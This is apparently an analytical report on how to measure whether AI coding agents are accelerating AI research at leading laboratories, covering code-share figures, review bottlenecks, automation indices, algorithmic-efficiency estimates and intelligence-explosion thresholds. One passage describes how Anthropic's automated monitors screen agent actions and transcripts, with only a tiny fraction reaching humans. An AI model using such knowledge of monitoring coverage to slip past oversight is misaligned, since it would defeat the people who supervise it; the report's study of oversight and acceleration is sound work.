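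The table below is original to this report. It lists what should happen to seven records once coding agents have made code much easier to produce, assuming the number of chips stays the same. Merged code is code that a laboratory has accepted into its shared codebase.

| Record | Execution was the limit | Ideas are the limit | Computing power is the limit | Review is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
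| Code merged | Rises a lot | Rises, mostly through variations and extras | Rises | Rises, then levels off |
| Experiments run | Rise a lot | Rise, but few try anything new | Stay level, unless they get smaller | Rise, but many results go unchecked |
| Untested ideas | Fall | Run out | Pile up | Change little |
| Queues for processors | Short at first | Short | Grow | Change little |
| Review delays | Grow slightly | Change little | Change little | Grow a lot |
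| Headcount | Fewer programmers per project | More hiring for judgment | Little reason to hire | More experienced staff to check work |
| Split of spending | Towards running agents | Towards top researchers' pay | Towards chips for experiments | Towards people and tools that check work |

Merged code rises under all four accounts, at least for a while, so it can't show which limit applies. The number of untested ideas, the wait for chips and the delay in review distinguish the accounts much better, but companies publish little about these and a lot about code. Neither Anthropic's June essay nor OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how agents have changed the company's research, gives a typical waiting time for chips or for review.

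### Code written and merged

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says AI writes 80 per cent of his company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* points out that such claims help justify OpenAI's spending on computing power.

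The share of a company's code that Claude writes does not show whether more is getting done. Claude could write 80 per cent of the code without any project finishing sooner, if engineers used the time saved to correct its work. The share would also be 80 per cent if engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, but the company would then have five times as much code.

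Anthropic also counts lines of code per person. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The number had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Given the timing, agents probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic doesn't reward people for writing more lines, but it still says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

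The two figures are hard to reconcile. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent is still 1.6 times the engineer's total for that year. Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to be writing 60 per cent more code by hand, and one employee said they hadn't written any for about five months. The discrepancy probably comes from how the code is counted. Anthropic's software misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. For handwritten code not to have grown at all, Claude's share would have to be at least 87.5 per cent.

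Some of the extra code was clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fall in errors is better evidence of usefulness than the number of fixes, because it measures a result. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it hadn't been worth four years of an engineer's time. The case shows that useful maintenance had gone undone for lack of engineering time, but it doesn't show that the same lack had been slowing research.

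The volume of code is also growing outside AI research. GitHub, the site that hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year, but few people would say that software is improving 14 times as fast.

### From code to something people use

Two studies of software developers outside the laboratories help show how much of the extra code turns into something useful. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and found that pull requests reached 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change that normally needs someone's approval before it joins the shared code, so an increase in proposals doesn't necessarily mean more finished software.

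Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. At that maximum, developers do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release. The typical gap is probably smaller, because 180 per cent is the largest effect on coding.

Several things could explain why releases increased less than coding. Testing, approval and deciding what to build may take as long as before. Each release may also contain more than it used to, so counting releases would miss part of the gain. Downloads depend on demand as well as quality. If developers release 30 per cent more software but users install the same number of programs, average downloads per release will fall even if the software is better.

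Code written inside a laboratory goes through a similar series of steps, although it doesn't compete for downloads. OpenAI says that much of AI research aims to get an improvement into one of the company's core models, and that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. A laboratory could therefore count proposed changes, merged changes, completed experiments, improvements that held up when repeated, and improvements that entered a core training run. Suppose that over a year these counts grow to 3, 2.8, 2.5, 1.3 and 1.2 times their starting values. The largest drop is between completed experiments and repeatable improvements, so the laboratory should look for a shortage of good ideas, or for experiments too small or careless to give a reliable answer. A sharp drop between proposed and merged changes would instead suggest a bottleneck in review.

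### Code review as a new bottleneck

Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff began to produce more code. The company describes this as a sign of Amdahl's law.

This is easy to believe. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours a week reading colleagues' changes. With eight times as much code, reading it all as carefully would take 32 hours. She can let the changes wait, skim them, or leave some of the checking to a machine.

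Anthropic has automated part of code review. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. In a test on old code, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. Earlier checks had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain. But the test didn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch would get past Claude. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the old code, and a Claude reviewer may be worse at finding mistakes in code that another copy of Claude wrote, since both may misunderstand the same thing.

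Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. Better code needs fewer corrections, but someone still has to check that it is better. Anthropic expects people eventually to stop writing code and only review it. If they then review code more slowly than Claude writes it, review will limit all of Anthropic's AI development.

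A laboratory that measures only review delays can miss this bottleneck. If reviewers handle eight times as much code by spending an eighth as long on each change, the delays stay short and the mistakes turn up later. To detect this, Chan and colleagues, who proposed the screen-tracking software described earlier, suggest that a company randomly sample AI-generated code, data analyses and logs of monitored training runs. For each sample, the company would record what kind of human review it received, what defects people found, how serious they were, and whether they were found before or after the work went into use.

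If more defects are found late while delays stay level, that would suggest reviewers are overloaded. The comparison works only if the company uses "review" consistently, since the word can cover a glance or a full audit. The company also has to look equally hard for defects in every period. Existing checks may catch human mistakes better than AI ones, which would make the AI's work appear cleaner than it is.

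People at Anthropic can read only a tiny part of what its agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see at most about one in a million through this system. The monitoring checks for dangerous behaviour, so someone else still has to assess the quality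 of the research.

### Experiments and agents at OpenAI

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. In the table, this is a better sign of acceleration than merged code, because experiments should stay level if chips are the limit. But OpenAI says its computing power also grew significantly over the period. If chips tripled while experiments doubled, the extra chips could explain the entire increase.

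Dividing the number of experiments by computing power would help. Sorting experiments by size would also help, since agents can raise the count by splitting one experiment into ten small ones. OpenAI publishes neither the ratio nor a breakdown by size.

A disruption in August gives better evidence about chips. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. Astra-class work had therefore been using about a quarter of the combined total, which fell by only about 2 per cent.

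If a lack of ideas or code had been limiting this research, many of the freed chips should have sat idle for a while. Instead, researchers apparently had other experiments to run within days, as they would if those experiments had been waiting for chips. The switch shows that there were more experiments than chips to run them on, but not that the extra experiments were worth much, because a reserved chip isn't necessarily doing useful work and people will find some use for free chips, even a poor one.

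OpenAI's records also contain a fairly direct sign that one part of execution has become easier. Several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Researchers still have good reason to ask for help when an agent can't fix their problem, so these declines are harder to inflate than counts of lines of code.

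OpenAI gives several measures of how much its researchers use agents, including running time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they ran for less total time than people worked. This doesn't mean that OpenAI has four times as much research labour, because an agent can spend an hour on a task that takes a person ten minutes, or do a week of a person's work in that hour.

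The median OpenAI researcher now uses more than $600 of agent work a day, at the prices the company charges customers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced OpenAI's chart, which shows about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the jump may reflect a higher price per word rather than more work. At $600 a day, agents cost $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, a substantial amount even for an ordinary researcher. The top tenth of users each use more than $7,000 a day.

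The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding agents is hard to interpret without the starting share, which can't have been above 1 per cent. If the share went from 0.02 to 2 per cent, the agents took almost no compute away from experiments. If it went from 0.5 to 50 per cent, half of the company's research chips now run agents instead of experiments, and managers must think the agents' work is worth the loss. A large final share would therefore be good evidence that the company had been short of labour, while a small one would be compatible with every column of the table.

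OpenAI also classified its researchers' use of agents, measured in tokens, by type of work, using a list of research activities from Epoch AI. Between January and August 2026, use grew in every category. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs have since grown notably. High-level planning is still a very small share of the total. This suggests that agents mostly carry out research that people have chosen. But a good decision may take one sentence to write down and thousands of lines of code to carry out, so agents could influence planning a good deal without using many tokens.

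### The automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this it means a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The claim is therefore about carrying out research tasks, which such a system could do well even if the laboratory had run out of ideas.

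The same report shows that over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, since the definition includes human direction. But these tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. The models also improved during those six months, so the newest ones may need less help than the figure suggests.

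How much an intervention matters depends on how long it takes. If an agent does a six-hour task and the researcher spends 40 minutes checking on it and 20 minutes correcting it, she still saves five hours. If she has to read everything the agent did to find out that it went wrong, she may save almost nothing. A count of interventions doesn't distinguish these cases. It also leaves out the tasks that failed despite her help, which probably took the most time per useful result.

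OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. In research, these are likely to include many of the tasks that are hardest to check. Anthropic's comparable figure, a 76 per cent success rate on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, has a similar weakness. A Claude judge counted a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction, so a session with a mistake nobody noticed could count as a success.

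### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI isn't involved. At AL3, it collaborates, and can do large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4, it leads, and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works without people, from finding the problem to putting a tested solution into use. Anthropic puts more than 90 per cent of its research and development at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

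Short descriptions of the index can easily make it sound stronger than it is. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes Claude as driving the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the 26 per cent as work "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision". Completing most of a task is a weaker achievement than completing all of it, and if the remaining part is deciding whether the result is right, the person may still be doing the part that takes the most skill.

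The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the jump from under 1 to 26 per cent. Suppose a researcher gives Claude a little less guidance each month. Her task stays at AL3 until she moves from close direction to supervision, and then the whole task is counted as AL4. If many researchers reach that point in the same summer, the index rises sharply even though their work has been changing gradually all year.

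Extra work can raise the index too. Suppose people led all 100 of a laboratory's tasks in February. In August they still lead the same 100, and Claude leads 35 new ones that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 per cent, but the original research is going no faster. An index that weighted tasks by their value would handle this better, but people may not agree on the values.

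Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to do the rating. Written records leave out what people settle in conversation, which probably includes many decisions about what to work on. Claude may also rate itself too generously. A steady bias would distort the trend less than the level, but the bias could change if a newer model does the later ratings, or if agents write more of the records being rated.

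Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Anthropic could test how large the problem is by having people rate a random sample of tasks from February and August, with the dates removed, and comparing their ratings with Claude's. The same version of Claude should rate the tasks from both months.

Even a perfect index would provide little information about the bottleneck, because under Amdahl's law one remaining human activity can limit the pace of the whole research process. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating that activity might then speed up research dramatically while barely changing such an index.

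### Headcount, computing power and spending

The same group proposes three measures from a company's personnel and financial records. They are easier to collect than an index of automation, and auditors can check them, but a change in any of them could have several explanations.

Headcount means the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team, excluding people who build products or work in sales and administration. If agents do work that used to need people, a company may employ fewer researchers, but it may also hire more. While agents can do only part of the job, each person who does the rest becomes more valuable, so headcount can keep rising until automation is nearly complete. Hiring also depends on funding and strategy changes. A company that wanted to look more or less automated could move engineers between research and product teams without changing what anyone does.

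The mix of staff is better evidence of what limits a laboratory's research than the total headcount. A laboratory short of reviewers would probably hire experienced people who can tell good work from bad, while one short of chips has little reason to hire anyone. But a laboratory short of ideas would also hire experienced people, and job titles rarely show whether they were hired to review work or to come up with ideas.

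Chan, Padarath and colleagues would also track how widely researchers differ in performance, because a widening gap could mean that some people get far more out of AI than others. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers already use agents more than ten times as much as the median, but this is a gap in use, and performance is much harder to measure. Counting code changes favors people who let agents write a lot of code, and using compute budgets as a proxy favors people who are good at getting chips.

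A company's compute records show how it divides its chips among training, experiments, evaluation, its own coding and research agents, and customers. A shift towards internal agents suggests automation, especially if their compute use grows faster than customers'. If both double, the company may just be getting bigger. A popular new product would also lower the agents' share even if they were doing more research than before, and a more efficient model could do the same research on fewer chips.

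Companies may also label the same work differently. An agent that writes training examples might count as internal agent use at one company and as training at another. Anthropic reports that in one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven work. Ghaffary reported this as 6 to 12 per cent for safety monitoring, which is a much narrower activity. A single week may also be unrepresentative, and a company could choose to publish a flattering one.

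Epoch AI, an outside organization, now estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and running models. But it can't see which jobs belong to a researcher's experiment and which to her coding agent. A company could record this by having its scheduler tag each job when it starts, and random checks would make the tags harder to manipulate.

Capital share is the percentage of research and development spending that goes on computing:

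capital share = research computing costs / total research and development spending × 100

The laboratory from the previous section spends $600 million on chips and $300 million on researchers, so its capital share is 67 per cent, ignoring other costs. If it spends another $300 million on coding agents, the share rises to 75 per cent. Spending that money on a bigger training run instead would raise the share just as much, though no work would have moved from people to AI. If chip prices fall by a quarter and nothing else changes, the share drops from 67 to 60 per cent. To interpret capital share, a reader therefore also needs to know how the laboratory distributes its compute, and preferably the number of chips as well as their cost.

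Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for a more useful split into people, data, experimental compute, and the compute that runs AI for research. This would distinguish the training run from the coding agents in the example. They also ask what share of technical advances AI produces, which is a closer measure of research output than a share of code or tasks. Companies would need a rule for shared credit, since an agent may carry out a person's idea or suggest an idea that a person then makes work.

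*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the public evidence on automated AI research currently depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". A company raising money has a reason to publish its fastest-growing numbers, while one worried about regulation may play down how much it has automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to submit standard reports to officials and independent auditors. These would include how companies divide their spending and how much shortages of computing power hold them back.

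Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. If they can read the scheduler's logs and the history of code reviews, they could calculate monthly waiting times for chips and for approval without publishing anything about the experiments. They could also check how long the ideas on researchers' lists have gone untested, and whether anyone still thinks those ideas are worth trying.

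## Judging whether AI progress itself has sped up

A laboratory's records can show that agents write most of its code and that its researchers run more experiments than before, but not whether its models are improving faster. For that, someone has to measure the models. They then have to estimate how much of any change came from AI, because chips, staff and budgets have been growing at the same time.

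Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Growth at a constant rate gives steady progress, but a company that raises more money and starts buying chips faster will get better models sooner, whether or not it uses agents.

Ideally, we would compare a company with another that had the same chips, staff and budget over the same months but no AI help, or only help from an older model. No such pair exists, so researchers mostly compare a company with its own past and assume that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued.

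That assumption can fail in either direction. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year on some index before it used agents and still gain 15 with them. If improvements were getting harder to find and the company would have slowed to 12 points without AI, then AI has made its progress 25 per cent faster, though the trend looks unchanged. Suppose instead that the models now gain 20 points a year, a third more than before. If a bigger budget alone would have brought 18, AI accounts for only two of the five extra points.

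Research gains also reach the public late. A better training method found in March may have to wait for the next large training run, and then for testing and release. The training run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. A public score in December may therefore reflect research done in the spring, with the AI agents available then.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

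Algorithmic efficiency comes closest to measuring the research itself, because it removes the effect of bigger training runs. One way to estimate it is to track how much training a model needs to reach a fixed level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is weak evidence about the abilities that current models have and GPT-2 lacked.

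To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers usually take a model's total improvement, subtract what they would expect from extra training compute, and credit the rest to algorithms. On the ECI, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 15. Suppose a new model scores 17 points more than its predecessor and used five times the compute. Reaching that score with the old methods would have taken about 13.7 times the predecessor's compute, so the new methods are 13.7/5, or about 2.7, times as efficient.

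Any error in the compute figure causes an error in the estimated gain. If the company used only three times as much compute, the same model implies a 4.6-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain, so the method is least reliable for the years when coding agents could have had an effect.

Published rates vary a great deal. These are the ones that Cunningham and colleagues and Chan, Winter and colleagues cite.

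| What the estimate covers | Year published | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 2025 | 1.5x |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2025 | 2.5x |
| Pre-training | 2024 | 3x |
| All of training | 2025 | 3.5x |
| Training compute for a given capability | 2025 | about 6x |
| All of training | 2026 | 10x |

Some of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. Estimates for pre-training leave out later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which can raise scores a lot for relatively little compute. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Much higher figures also circulate, but they describe the cost of running a finished model. For example, the price of a given level of performance is estimated to fall 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and part of that fall comes from better chips.

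Researchers also disagree about what counts as an algorithm. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text used for pre-training. If a company buys better data from a supplier, its measured efficiency rises even though its own research has not sped up.

A deeper problem is that some methods pay off only in large training runs. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains at high compute and fairly small ones at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

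C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, C is 100. If compute then doubles and the algorithms stay the same, C rises to 20 × 20, or 400. Someone who estimates efficiency by dividing capability by compute will find that it has doubled, from 10 to 20, even though nobody has discovered anything. So part of what the literature calls algorithmic progress may be existing algorithms working better with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have developed methods that benefit from more compute because compute was growing, and that they might look for different ones if it stopped.

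The safest way to judge acceleration is to apply one method to every year. A rise from an estimate of 3x in a 2024 paper to 10x in a 2026 paper mostly reflects a change in what the researchers measured.

### The slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is easier to track because it doesn't need an estimate of training compute, but it mixes research gains with the effect of bigger training runs. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

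AI assistance is unlikely to have caused that near-doubling, which came too early. The first preview of Claude Code came out ten months after the break, and any gains from using the chatbots of April 2024 would have taken months to reach a released model. A likelier cause is that companies had begun to train models to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI did with o1 later that year. To judge the effect of coding agents, we should compare today's rate with 15 points a year instead of 8.

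By that standard, little has changed. In a later estimate, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score rose at about 12 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But two models are a poor basis for a trend, because one slightly weak release makes the period before it look slow and the period after it look fast.

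The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that AI progress had not sped up. He also read the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. The ECI supports his general point, because its trend line stayed about as steep as before while agents went from a preview to writing most of the code at leading laboratories.

The best reply is that a real speed-up in research could be almost invisible in the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training compute and algorithmic efficiency contribute to capability in the same way, which gives

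ECI points per year = 6.5 × [ln(growth in training compute) + ln(growth in efficiency)]

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute adds about 10 points a year to the index and better algorithms add about 7. The total of 17 is a little above what Epoch AI measured, but close enough to be useful. If AI made algorithmic research 1.3 times as fast, the index would gain about two extra points a year, or one point after six months. That would be easy to miss, since one point is also the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even doubling research speed would make the index rise only about 40 per cent faster, and only after a delay.

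AI could also have contributed to progress even if the trend line stayed straight. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research effort has had to roughly triple every year to keep progress steady. If agents supplied part of the latest tripling, they helped keep the line straight. Naam's argument is therefore strong against the claim that progress was already several times faster by the summer of 2026, but weak against the more modest claim that AI had made research 1.3 or 1.5 times as fast.

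### When faster progress would sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results may speed it up again. Whether this loop fades or builds depends on how much of the speedup carries over from one round to the next. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if a company adds no people or training compute. A company could double its pace of progress and still be far from self-sustaining acceleration.

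They describe the loop with three elasticities. One is the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort (again people, AI and computing power combined). Another elasticity describes how much research effort grows when models become more capable, and the last describes how much more capable models become when efficiency rises. The acceleration sustains itself if

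return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing two growth rates. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The response of capability to efficiency is the 6.5 in the formula for the ECI. Almost no data exist on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate that this response would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. For example, Anthropic would have had to become about 15 per cent more productive at research just by switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

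To see whether that has happened, Cunningham and colleagues take the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code, and Opus 4.8. They assume no uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold uplift at the end, the figure from Anthropic's poll of its researchers. The gain per point is then

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9 per cent, well short of 15. (The poll concerned Mythos Preview, so the calculation mixes two models.) With an uplift of 2 instead of 4, the gain is about 4 per cent per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, uplift would have had to grow to nearly 12.

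Suppose somebody finds an improvement that makes training 10 per cent more efficient. Models gain about 0.6 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, effort rises by about 5.5 per cent, which eventually makes training another 5.5 per cent more efficient, then another 3 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink each round and add up to something over 20 per cent. If each point raised research effort by 15 per cent, each round would add as much as the one before.

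Even the 4 per cent figure is probably too high, because individual uplift overstates the growth in research effort. An agent that makes a researcher twice as productive doesn't double the number of chips available for her experiments. Suppose the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is about a third, in line with the share of training costs that went to salaries. A twofold uplift then multiplies research effort by the cube root of 2, or 1.26, and a fourfold uplift multiplies it by 1.6. The gains per ECI point fall to 1.5 and 3 per cent respectively.

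The threshold is much less certain than it appears from those figures, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table shows how the threshold changes with other published growth rates when everything else stays the same.

| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9% |
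| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10x a year, the poll's fourfold uplift would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But together with compute growing 4.5-fold, that rate implies that the ECI should rise by about 25 points a year, and it has been rising by 14 or 15. The lower rates fit the index much better, which is a reason to prefer a threshold nearer 15 per cent.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think research effort is probably becoming more responsive to capability, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A company could therefore be above the threshold for its newest model even if its average is below it.

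It could also cross the threshold only briefly, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates that part's compute, training becomes only twice as efficient, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration limited to skills that are easy to check, such as optimising code, which would help AI research without making models much better at other work.

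In a separate note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine economists behind the model, call its calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The case that a turning point is near

Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote their September 2026 paper as a warning. The 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They accept that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They worry most about an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less.

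Part of their case is the number of AI researchers a company could run. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a human researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000. That gives 20 million researchers, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models.

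More researchers would run into diminishing returns, so the outcome depends on how quickly those set in. Chan, Winter and colleagues use the same kind of equation as the AI Futures Project:

growth in A per year = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software quality, E is research labour, β again measures how much harder it gets to find improvements, and λ measures how much additional labour helps. If AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to A, then progress accelerates whenever λ/β is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9.

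At the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

The strongest objection, which they raise, is that all the data come from years when compute was growing rapidly. If part of the measured software progress needed the extra chips, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less, and the true ratio would be lower. The estimates are also imprecise, and in two of the three areas the 90 per cent interval includes ratios below 1, which would mean that progress slows down.

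The result is sensitive to small changes in the exponents. If λ were 1.21, at the lower end of the central estimates, instead of 1.40, the tenfold acceleration would take about two and a half years instead of one and a half. If λ equaled β, it would never happen. The calculation also assumes that AI already does all of the research, so it describes what might follow full automation, not how close full automation is.

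Chan, Winter and colleagues reply that companies may find ways round a chip shortage, for instance by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. They also note that existing estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pre-training, which would raise the ratio. Neither side has the data to settle this. People can doubt an imminent explosion without believing that progress is constant, and the newest evidence suggests that progress isn't constant at one company.

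### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. The company checks each new model against this threshold and found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. On 1 September 2026, the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 described that model's effect on Anthropic's research as in line with current trends.

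In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". It also reported that outside testing was consistent with this and that the model was still far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

This test is hard to pass. One fast quarter doesn't count as sustained, and a company whose pace doubles partly because it has more chips passes only if AI alone accounts for a doubling. The test is harder still if Anthropic measures pace by capability scores, because training compute also raises those scores. If compute adds 10 points a year and algorithms add 7, as in the earlier calculation, algorithmic research would have to become more than three times as fast to double the total. AI could therefore have a large effect on research even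 if the result is negative.

On 5 November, after 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, METR published a much closer look, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and thinks AI's contribution has been growing.

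If training compute kept adding 10 points a year while the total rose from 17 to 32, algorithms went from adding 7 points a year to adding 22, which is about three times as fast. The ends of METR's interval would correspond to roughly two and five times. These inputs are industry-wide estimates, so Anthropic's true figures may differ, but at any company whose compute grew steadily, research would have to speed up more than scores did.

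Epoch AI's public ECI trend showed no such change, but it follows the best released model from any company, while METR's figure covers only Anthropic and includes unreleased models. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October. If Anthropic sped up while its rivals didn't, the public trend would hardly change until Anthropic pulled ahead and released the resulting models. METR's figures, which came out after Naam wrote his essay, are the best evidence against it.

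The report also gives an example of individual uplift far exceeding overall progress. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Their company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast. METR collected the staff's estimates through informal polls and interviews, so they are probably inflated. Even if they were accurate, a 12-fold gain in labour that makes up a third of research effort would multiply the total by only 2.3.

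The doubling between the two models may matter more than the 12. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a doubling of research effort meets the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if it takes no more than about 4.5 ECI points of improvement. The newer model could plausibly be within 4.5 points of Mythos 5, so the doubling in staff reports, taken at face value, is near the threshold. After allowing for labour's one-third share, however, the same doubling would meet the threshold only if it took no more than about 1.5 points, and so small an improvement is much less likely over several months.

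According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models came out on 9 November. Anthropic concluded that they don't cross the acceleration threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company can't be confident of this a few days after METR's estimate of 1.9, which might be as high as 3.

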